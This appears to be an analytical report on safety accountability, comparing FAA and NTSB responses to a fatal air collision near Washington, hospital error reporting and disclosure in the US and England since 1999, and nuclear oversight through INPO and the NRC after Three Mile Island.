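The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the fatal collision and removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts about six weeks later. The NTSB judged that this went further than it had asked. Controllers had been proposing to move the route for over a decade, so it was probably less essential than they had been led to believe. The FAA also cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised the limit to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and an increase in tower staffing. In May 2026 it said it had stopped using visual separation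 between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

FAA officials admitted at the hearing that the agency had missed the signs. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, has since announced that a single safety management system will replace the separate ones in different branches. Such a system is a routine for finding hazards, reducing them and checking the results. The change could help, although the air traffic branch already had such a system on paper. The FAA also reassigned the tower's managers. This held the tower accountable to some extent, but several of the warnings had stalled elsewhere in the agency.

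In July 2026 Homendy said the country was "no closer" to closing many of the safety gaps. In September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*. The number of recommendations still open may be well above 11, because the NTSB can also keep one open while it waits for the FAA to finish acceptable work.

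One of the disputes concerns equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft and sounds an alert. In an NTSB simulation, it would have given the jet's crew 59 seconds' warning. The crew got about 19 seconds, from an older system that did not call out the helicopter's position. The NTSB had urged the FAA to require this equipment since 2008. As recently as November 2024, the FAA declined to add to its existing requirements. AVweb reported that the FAA had still not said whether it would seek a rule.

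### Accountability after the deaths

Defenders of the American system can reply that the investigation was itself a demanding form of accountability, which few industries face. The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, put 50 to 60 people on the case, gathered 19,000 pages of evidence and questioned FAA and Army officials in public for three days, with victims' families in the room. It then published findings that listed the FAA, the government's own regulator, first among the causes.

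The reply is correct but incomplete. Bovens's definition requires a forum that can demand an explanation and pass judgement, and the NTSB did both, although it complained that the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over information. But the NTSB cannot impose its remedies, so the consequences depend largely on the FAA and Congress. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 that failed in the House, and the House passed a different one in April 2026. Congress then left for its August recess without agreeing on a final version, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026). In November, a review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academies found that some weaknesses in the safety system persisted.

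The larger problem is that nobody outside the FAA could demand an explanation before the crash, either in 2013, when the controllers first asked for the route to be moved, or in 2023, when the chart office turned down the hotspots. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where they happen. This would partly fix the problem, because airlines, local officials and reporters could see a cluster forming over a river before anyone died there. In February 2026, Homendy told senators that the FAA had started to evaluate its data but had not come up with a simple definition of a close call.

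## Error reporting and disclosure in hospitals since 1999

American hospitals took up error reporting on a national scale about 25 years after aviation did, largely because of an estimate of how many hospital patients medical errors killed. Late in 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, put the number at between 44,000 and 98,000 a year. Even the lower figure exceeded the number of Americans who died in road accidents each year.

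The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) estimated deaths from medical errors by applying the results of two earlier studies to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997. In those studies, reviewers had searched patients' records for injuries caused by treatment rather than disease.

| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | More than 30,000 | 15,000 |
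| Admissions with an injury caused by care | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of those injuries judged preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Share of those injuries that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Committee's estimate of US deaths from error | 98,000 | 44,000 |

Multiplying the New York figures together gives 98,000. The same calculation for Colorado and Utah gives only about 34,000, so the committee must have reached 44,000 another way. The calculation also assumes that preventable injuries are as deadly as unavoidable ones.

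Critics mostly accepted that care injured about 3% of patients, but objected to how the committee had estimated preventable deaths from those injuries. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000), a review of the committee's evidence, found that the original studies had not defined a preventable injury or formally tested whether judgements about preventability were reliable. Troyen Brennan, who had worked on the New York study, complained that its reviewers had never decided whether errors caused the injuries.

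Rodney Hayward, a researcher in the veterans' health service, then had doctors review 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. They judged 6% of the deaths probably or definitely preventable, but often disagreed about which ones. Hayward's team estimated that there were 5,000 to 15,000 preventable deaths a year nationally, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*. A defender of the IOM estimate replied in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) that 6% was remarkably close to the 8% found in New York. He also suspected that doctors who had followed the public dispute wanted to show that things were not so bad.

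A later estimate falls between the two. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, a 2020 analysis by Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues, pooled eight studies covering 12,503 deaths and found that reviewers considered 3.1% of them preventable. That would mean about 22,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, about 7,000 of them among people otherwise expected to live more than three months. The pooled studies came from Canada and Europe (Medical Xpress, *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows*, 2020), so the US figure is also an extrapolation.

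The estimate of 98,000 deaths was therefore probably several times too high. But the case for reporting errors did not depend on that number, because injuries to 3% of patients would justify a serious effort even if hardly any of them died.

### Two systems proposed, one built

The Institute of Medicine committee recommended two reporting systems, one for accountability and one for learning. The first would require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to their state government, which would investigate, order corrections and publish its findings. The committee compared these events to the airline accidents that the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and considered it inappropriate for hospitals to ask to keep them confidential. The second system would collect voluntary reports of near misses and minor harm, and the law would keep those reports out of court. The committee's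 leading example of this kind of system was the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

At least a third of the states already had some form of compulsory reporting system, but the results were not encouraging. Colorado received 17 reports in its first two years, while New York received about 20,000 a year. Few states looked for patterns in the reports, and many said they had no money to do so. The committee warned that collecting reports without analysing them could do harm by using up people's goodwill. It cited concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop the heart. Patients kept dying because hospitals stocked the drug on their wards, even though several systems collected reports of drug errors.

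Congress created only a voluntary reporting system. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital sign up with a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses errors and suggests improvements. Regulators and health insurers cannot serve as patient safety organisations. Whatever the hospital prepares for the organisation is confidential, and with few exceptions a court cannot demand it. The patient's medical record is not protected in this way, so an injured patient can still sue based on what it contains. The organisation may pass its reports to a national database after removing names.

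The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), an internal watchdog, found in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that only three of the 44 patient safety organisations known to work with hospitals sent anything to the national database in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation told the investigators that it alone collects 500,000. The federal agency in charge cannot require contributions and accepts reports only in its own standard format. Of five organisations that HHS OIG interviewed, four had altered that format and the fifth did not use it.

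Congress intended the legal protection to encourage reporting, but it has also caused problems. Some state courts have read it narrowly, and state inspectors have asked hospitals for material that the hospitals believed was protected. Some hospitals fear that the department will punish them for what they send to the database. Patient advocates, by contrast, told the investigators that some hospitals may be reporting events mainly to hide them from families. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens, but the law makes it possible, and most of the organisations interviewed refused reports from patients.

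The scheme has had some local success, but it lacks ASRS's reach across a whole industry. By 2019, more than half of acute care hospitals had joined an organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable.

Compulsory error reporting remained a state responsibility. In 2008, 25 states and the District of Columbia had such a system for hospitals, and by 2018 the number of states had risen to 26.

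In 2003 the National Health Service (NHS) opened the National Reporting and Learning System, a single system for England and Wales that collected reports of incidents of every severity. A nurse or doctor filed a report with the hospital, and the hospital forwarded a copy without staff names. National reviewers read the accounts of deaths and severe harm and could alert every hospital to a danger. By the middle of the 2010s the system was receiving around 1.5 million reports a year, and the NHS treated a high number from any one hospital as a sign of a healthy safety culture. The NHS began moving to a successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events, in 2021 and closed the old system in 2024. The new service is easier to use outside hospitals and records psychological harm separately from physical harm.

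### How much harm the reports capture

Incident reports alone can't show how many incidents went unreported. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) therefore started with patients' records. Reviewers read the records of a national sample of people on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans, and noted each harm that care had caused. Investigators then asked the hospitals what they had on file about each one. They repeated the study with patients discharged ten years after the first group and published the results in July 2025.

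| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Present in the hospital's own systems | 14% | 35%, and another 16% unclear |
| Investigated by the hospital | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change at the hospital | 5 | 11 |
| Reported to outside authorities as required | At most 3 of 35 | 5 of 15 |

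The rise from 14% to 35% may not reflect any progress in getting staff to report, because the two reviews counted different things. The earlier review counted only incident reports that staff had filed. The later one, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, counted anything in any surveillance system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. Hospitals can improve at both without nurses or doctors becoming more willing to admit errors.

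The last row also has problems. The 2008 figure covers state rules and all the harm events, while the 2018 figure adds federal rules on infections and covers only events the hospital already had in its systems. Hospitals also answered the second survey in 2023, five years after treating the patients, and the investigators counted "don't know" as a failure to report. With only 15 events, a few forgotten reports would change the result considerably.

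*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (HHS OIG, 2025) describes a patient who arrived with sepsis and abdominal pain and waited five days for surgery on dying bowel tissue. The patient died, and the reviewing physician attributed the death to the delay. State rules required the hospital to report the case, but the hospital could not say whether it had.

Under the two-system plan of 1999, the committee put serious harm in the compulsory system partly because such harm is easy to identify and hard to conceal. But in the 2025 review, hospitals were no more likely to have captured serious events than temporary ones. Teaching hospitals, which tend to have the most complicated patients, missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals missed 46%, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review.

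Hospitals rarely cited fear of punishment as a reason for missing events. For 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered the event to be harm. For 18%, recording it was not standard practice, and for another 20%, staff could not distinguish the harm from the patient's disease. Hospitals conceded that they should have caught only 8%. The 2012 review had similar findings, and reported that 62% of all harm events went unreported because staff did not think of them as reportable. These answers cannot rule out fear, since a frightened nurse would probably not have told an administrator, and the administrator would not have told a federal investigator. But they suggest that a promise of immunity would not close most of the reporting gap, because staff who regard an infected wound as an ordinary complication of surgery do not think there is an error to report.

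Medicare's administrators could make hospitals track harm and learn from it, because hospitals need their approval to be paid. HHS OIG recommended that the administrators tell inspectors to prioritize the existing rule that requires this. The administrators neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was closed without action in November 2025.

Whether hospitals have become safer depends on which harms one counts. The same record reviews found that care harmed 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. These rates are far above the 3% found in the early studies, mainly because they include temporary harm. HHS OIG still used the 2018 figure in September 2025. Reviewers thought better care could have prevented 43% of the 2018 events.

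A larger study, *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients* (Eldridge et al., 2022), had more encouraging results. It tracked 21 specified kinds of harm in about 245,000 American patients from 2010 to 2019. The rate fell from 218 to 139 events per 1,000 discharges among heart attack patients, and from 204 to 130 among patients having major surgery. For patients outside the four groups the study singled out, the raw rate stayed at 70 from 2012 to 2019, though it fell a little after adjustment for the mix of patients. Hospitals seem to have reduced several harms that they chose to measure and work on, while the total harm that reviewers find by reading whole patient records has barely changed.

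### Too many reports, too few investigations

In *The problem with incident reporting*, Carl Macrae (2015), a British psychologist who studies safety, argues that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's example. He writes that for 15 years hospitals and health services had concentrated on reporting systems, with their online forms, categories, databases and statistics. They had put much less into investigating events after they were reported, arguing about the causes and changing how people work, which is how learning happens. As a result, they were collecting more information than they needed and not acting on it enough.

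The American figures fit his diagnosis. In the later review, hospitals had investigated about a third of the events for which there was enough information. When they decided not to investigate, they often said the harm was a known complication or the cause was obvious. An airline would investigate an engine failure even though engines are known to fail.

The volume of reports makes this worse, because a team that has to sort thousands of accounts of minor falls has less time for the one that reveals a faulty pump. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae by researchers who had analysed over 50,000 reports from general practice in England and Wales, argues that the written accounts contain useful lessons if somebody reads them properly. It agrees with him that simply seeking more reports was a mistake. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016)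 summarises another proposal, to concentrate on learning within each hospital. That would reduce the workload, but the lessons might then stay local, as they did with the railway review teams.

Staff notice when nothing comes of their reports. The Institute of Medicine had already reported in 2000 that people file more readily when they believe someone will use the information. It also described an experiment in which reporting rose when staff were paid for each report, then fell back when the payments stopped. Doctors are particularly reluctant to report, and nurses filed most of the reports in the 2012 review. Stewart, Harrison and Lawton (2013), in *Most doctors have negative experiences of reporting incidents*, attributed this reluctance to both fear of punishment and a lack of confidence in what reporting achieves.

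England has since moved some way towards Macrae's position. In 2017 it set up a national body to investigate selected safety problems in health care, as he and a colleague had urged. Since October 2023, the law has restricted the body's disclosure of evidence from witnesses. In 2022 the NHS dropped its framework for serious incidents, which had produced many routine investigations, and told hospitals to investigate the events from which they could learn most. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a family whose case offers no new lessons may get a less thorough investigation than before. That is a loss if hospitals owe families an investigation.

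### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. When Vaught could not find it under Murphey's name in the computerised medicine cabinet, she used an override, typed "VE" and selected vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. Nobody was monitoring Murphey, who stopped breathing and died the next day. Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it.

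The hospital fired Vaught and reached a confidential settlement with the family. It did not report the fatal error to state or federal authorities, although the rules required it to, and the county medical examiner, who did not know about the vecuronium, recorded the death as natural. The authorities learned of the error the following year from an anonymous tip. Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital had to submit a plan of correction to Medicare's administrators but faced no criminal charge.

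The case would have been hard to judge even under a just culture, because there was evidence of both honest error and recklessness. Vaught missed a warning on the cap of the vial and had to mix the drug from powder, although Versed comes as a liquid. But she testified that nurses at Vanderbilt used the override every day, and the hospital had been having trouble with the cabinets' software. A better cabinet would have required users to type more than two letters before it released a drug that stops people breathing.

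After the verdict, the American Nurses Association warned of a "chilling effect" on error reporting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare wants to fly as high as the aviation industry. Can it?*. This was a prediction, and one case cannot show how many nurses now keep quiet. But nurses almost certainly noticed how differently Vaught and the hospital were treated, which was a very poor way to encourage candour. Vaught told the truth, including in a recorded interview that prosecutors later played to the jury, and lost her career. The hospital kept the death from the authorities for most of a year and carried on operating.

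Admirers of the aviation model tend to overlook that it would not protect a pilot in a case like this one, because the FAA's waiver of penalties does not cover accidents. In 2024, Kentucky tried to address prosecutions for fatal errors directly, with a law that shields health workers from criminal liability for mistakes unless their conduct was grossly negligent or worse.

### Telling the patient

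Reporting systems leave out injured patients. Lawyers had long advised hospitals to say little to them and fight any claim, because they assumed an honest explanation would end up as evidence.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began a policy of investigating unexpected injuries to patients and telling the patients what they had found. If the hospital concluded that the care had been unreasonable, it apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it explained why and was prepared to defend the staff in court.

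Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, used data from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after the disclosure program began. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and average monthly liability costs fell by more than half. However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. The university also insured itself and employed its own doctors, so it could make an offer without first persuading several insurers.

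A stricter test came from Massachusetts, where four hospitals adopted a similar programme. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2018) compared their trends with those at similar hospitals that had not. The rate of new claims and the cost of legal defence improved at some of the four. Other outcomes, including the time needed to resolve a claim, did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. This result is much weaker than Michigan's, but it answers the lawyers' main objection, because telling patients the truth does not seem to increase a hospital's liability.

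The benefit to patients is less clear. Mello and colleagues (2017) studied how the Massachusetts programme handled individual cases and found that 91% of the events did not meet its criteria for compensation. The median payment was $75,000. Only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit. Most patients may have been satisfied with an honest explanation, or they may have accepted the hospital's verdict on its own conduct because they could not check it. Hospitals in these programmes investigate events for which they could be held liable, and the patient's ability to go to court keeps them honest.

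England made disclosure a legal obligation after a public inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital found that the organisation running it was more concerned with its reputation than its patients. A statutory duty of candour took effect for NHS hospitals in November 2014 and for other care providers in April 2015. When an unintended or unexpected incident causes death or at least moderate harm, the provider must tell the patient or family in person as soon as it reasonably can. It must also apologise, say what it will do to find out more, and follow up in writing. The duty falls on the organisation, so a nurse does not risk prosecution under it for handling the conversation badly.

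The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, can prosecute a provider that fails in this duty. In its first such prosecution, which ended in September 2020, the court fined a Plymouth hospital trust £1,600 and ordered it to pay nearly £11,000 in costs. The trust had been slow to explain and apologise for what happened to a 91-year-old woman who died after a procedure tore her oesophagus. These sums are negligible for a large hospital, although the publicity may have done some harm.

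The government opened a review of the duty in December 2023 and published the responses to its call for evidence in November 2024. Many respondents complained that providers applied the duty inconsistently or treated it as a formality, and that the regulator did too little to enforce it. The responses suggest that the law has been more effective at getting providers to send letters than to talk frankly, but they do not measure how often hospitals comply, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call.

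### Hospitals and cockpits

Hospital leaders have compared hospitals with airlines for decades, usually unfavourably. Jimmy Chung, a surgeon and the medical chief of a hospital purchasing group, told Becker's Hospital Review that if airlines made as many mistakes as health care does, about 460 planes would crash every day. The comparison is misleading because airline passengers are mostly healthy when they board, whereas about two-thirds of the preventable deaths in the 2020 estimate were of patients with less than three months to live.

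Plane crashes are impossible to overlook because they are rare, kill many people at once and leave visible wreckage. Helmreich, a psychologist who studied both cockpits and operating theatres, observed in *On error management* (2000) that medical harm happens to one patient at a time and seldom makes the national news. He thought this was why aviation had developed standard ways of investigating accidents and publishing the lessons, and medicine had not. This difference in visibility also explains why hospitals can miss half of the harm they cause.

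Aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, so a warning about one applies to all of them. In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of doctors and Lufthansa safety staff, point out that patients vary biologically and make their own decisions. They add that aviation has central, well-funded safety bodies, while those in health care are often fragmented. Fragmentation is the only one of these differences that a government could change. It is also a much bigger problem than human biology for the American database that received reports from three organisations in 2022.

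According to Ong and colleagues, medicine has nevertheless borrowed surgical checklists, the pause before an operation to confirm the details, simulation training and just culture from aviation. Hospitals have often adopted these practices without the rules that make them mandatory in aviation. European rules require airline pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, while eye surgeons, for example, rehearse a rare complication only when somebody organises a drill. Four operating theatres at Stanford Hospital have recorders modelled on flight recorders. The system blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes the recordings after 30 days, which makes it closer to ASRS than to the cockpit recorder that the NTSB plays back after a crash.

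The surgical checklist has had the most thorough testing. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced one at eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario later required checklists, and Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results at 101 of its hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Staff at nearly all of these hospitals said they were using the list. Perhaps they were ticking the boxes without having the conversation the list is supposed to start, or perhaps Ontario's surgery was already so safe that a checklist could do little to improve it.

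Anaesthesia has come closest to aviation's record. The Institute of Medicine reported that deaths had fallen from about two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s, before the 2005 law or England's national system existed. Anaesthetists studied their errors closely, then changed their monitoring equipment and agreed on common guidelines. Like the ground-warning device in airliners, an alarm that sounds when a patient's oxygen falls protects patients even on wards where staff don't report errors.

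## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: confidential peer review and public hearings

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. When emergency pumps came on automatically, the operators worried that the system was overfilling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the reactor core, which was badly damaged. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

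Operators at another plant had already made the same mistake. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that in September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. They were luckier because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core.

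The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants, both investigated. More than a year before the accident, an NRC official and an engineer at another power company each pointed out the danger too. But nobody told the plants what their operators should do, so, as with Flight 514, the people at the controls were not warned. Babcock & Wilcox had also not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its reactors.

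### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The president's commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, above the legal minimum. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. Its board consists mainly of the companies' chief executives. INPO inspects every plant, analyses events at each one, and warns the others, which is the step that failed after Davis-Besse.

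The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described INPO's inspections in 2011. About 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks watching how people worked and checking equipment. INPO shared useful lessons with the whole industry after removing the plant's name.

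Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and a former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

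Better grades also lowered what companies paid for insurance. Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to plants and losses when they cannot run. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and no company had ever tried.

INPO's peer review is accountability in Bovens's sense, although the forum is the industry itself. It also eases the conflict between learning and accountability, because INPO grades plants rather than workers, and the chief executive has to explain a bad grade.

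Companies accepted this treatment because they feared one another's accidents. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes how each company ran its plants as an "independent barony" before Three Mile Island. After the accident, they realized that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees argues that they united against the threat posed by unsafe power companies within the industry. It probably helped that most of them were then regional monopolies, so advising a struggling plant did not mean helping a competitor.

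Peer pressure was slow to work at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The industry concluded that INPO had real power, but INPO had complained for over two years before the NRC used its legal authority to close the plant.

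The oil spill commission thought INPO's methods could help oil companies, but saw obstacles. Drilling technology varies more than reactor technology, and oil companies guard it from their competitors. The commission also insisted that any oil industry counterpart to INPO stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

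### The dispute over secrecy

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) gives INPO's reasons for keeping its reports from the public. INPO argued that plant staff would tell inspectors less if newspapers might quote them. It also argued that publication would lead companies to defend their reputations and aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence, and would turn INPO into a second regulator. These arguments have considerable merit. A list of every way a plant falls short of excellence would alarm readers who did not know that the plant was meeting every legal requirement.

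But the secrecy also reduced what the NRC told the public. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year to warn plants of possible safety problems. GAO found that over two years the NRC had dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One dropped notice concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, so the public did not learn that other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had already covered the subject.

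In 1990 the NRC told its inspectors to read INPO's reports on their plants, but not to take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. A licensing board would see INPO's findings only if they bore on an issue that someone had raised, and NRC staff knew of no case in which this had happened. Residents challenging a licence were not allowed to read the reports, so they could hardly raise the findings themselves.

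Campaigners sued under the Freedom of Information Act for INPO's reports on plant events, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against them. After a more recent request for INPO reports, the NRC (2019) consulted INPO and withheld them as confidential commercial information. INPO has an advisory council of outsiders, including scientists and business executives, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The council advises INPO's board and does not answer to the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

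INPO's case for confidentiality is stronger for the inspectors' detailed notes than for the grades. The NRC already publishes its own assessments of each plant, and companies still operate the plants. One INPO grade has also become public, when a trade union, IBEW Local 97 (2021), told its members on a public web page that their plant had a 2, with hopes of a 1. Nobody seems to have tested whether staff would become less candid if INPO published the grades and kept the rest private.

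### What outsiders can see and contest

American plants must telephone the NRC within hours of certain events, such as an emergency shutdown, and often have to send a written report within 60 days. The NRC publishes these notices and reports with the plant's name, so local residents can learn far more about their nearest reactor than passengers can learn about an airline from ASRS. But the documents do not show how well a company runs its plant overall, and they do not entitle readers to a response.

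In 2018 the nuclear industry's trade association asked the NRC to stop requiring immediate notification of events short of an emergency, and the NRC agreed to consider the idea. In April 2026 the NRC was renewing its event-reporting forms without changes, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026).

Licensing hearings give outsiders more power. Someone with a sufficient stake in the outcome can ask to intervene, but must raise a specific objection to the application, called a contention. If a licensing board of three judges admits the contention, the company has to answer it, and the board decides. In January 1984 a board refused to license the Byron plant in Illinois because of poor quality control during construction, which local groups had challenged. The board approved the plant that October, after the company had reinspected the work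 at great expense. The local groups had helped force that reinspection, although they could not have stopped the plant by themselves.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that people can challenge an NRC licensing decision in court only if the NRC admitted them as parties to the hearing, and that sending in comments is not enough, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025).

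The NRC rewrote its hearing rules in 2026, after Congress and President Trump told it to license reactors faster. The changes affect both contested hearings and "mandatory" hearings, which the law requires for some licences even when nobody objects.

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| When a mandatory hearing takes place | After NRC staff finish their safety and environmental review | 30 days after the NRC formally accepts the application |
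| Who runs a mandatory hearing | Usually the NRC's commissioners | A staff facilitator |
| When a contested hearing starts | Usually after the staff review | As soon as practicable after the board admits a contention |
| How long a contested case takes | Often years | About 11 to 13.5 months, or under six for the simplest |

The rules for contested hearings apply to cases the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC left the basic tests for taking part unchanged, although objectors must now identify the legal requirement behind each contention. The NRC dropped plans to limit representation by non-lawyers, which would have hurt small local groups, and to make objectors argue their whole case before the board decided whether to hear it. The proposed version, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*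 (2026), estimated savings of $51.7 million over five years for the public, the industry and the government.

Faster hearings could help objectors too, since they also pay for years of litigation. But they may now have to argue their case while the staff are still examining the reactor. If the finished review reveals a new problem, they can file another contention, but after a set date they must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed case.

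The change to mandatory hearings is more drastic. *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the new policy as emphasising early public participation. Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group near the damaged plant, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) that the hearing now produces no findings and no binding outcome. The group is right that something has been lost, because the old hearing tested whether the staff had done their work properly and the new one takes place before they have done it. A bill in Congress would abolish the requirement for uncontested hearings, according to Exchange Monitor (2026).

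France instead gives local people a permanent commission at each major nuclear site. The government encouraged these local information commissions from 1981, and a 2006 law on nuclear transparency made them mandatory. Local politicians hold at least half the seats, alongside environmental groups, trade unions, experts and businesses. The operator must tell the commission about incidents and answer its questions, and the commission can pay for its own studies. The one at Fessenheim, near the German border, hired independent scientists to examine the plant's ten-yearly safety reviews. These commissions can't stop a reactor or force a ruling, so they are fairly low on Arnstein's ladder. But they keep asking questions for as long as the plant runs, whereas an American hearing ends when the NRC decides on the application.

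### Davis-Besse in 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck open 25 years earlier, found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel while repairing its cracked nozzles. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, a GAO investigation found that the plant may have had as little as two months left before an accident. NIRS also says the owner, FirstEnergy, had ignored multiple signs of corrosion to keep producing electricity.

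A lack of shared information does not explain this, since the NRC had publicly warned plants in 1988 that leaking acid could corrode steel parts of the reactor system. In 2001 it asked them about cracked nozzles, and its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy persuaded the agency to wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

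INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the damage either. Because its reports are secret, outsiders could not readily check whether its inspectors had missed the corrosion or had warned managers who did nothing. The public channels were no better, because event notices depend on the company recognising a problem and reporting it honestly. Licensing hearings take place when a company files an application, and Davis-Besse was running under its existing licence.

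### The safety record

American nuclear plants run much better than they did in 1979. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped".

No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. The president's commission judged from an earlier risk study that the industry should have expected one such accident in its first 400 reactor-years (years of operation summed across all reactors). At that rate, there would have been about ten more in the more than 4,000 reactor-years since. The risk has probably fallen, but the estimate may also have been too high, and luck may have played a part. Even if the risk had never changed, a single accident would have had about a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first tenth of the record.

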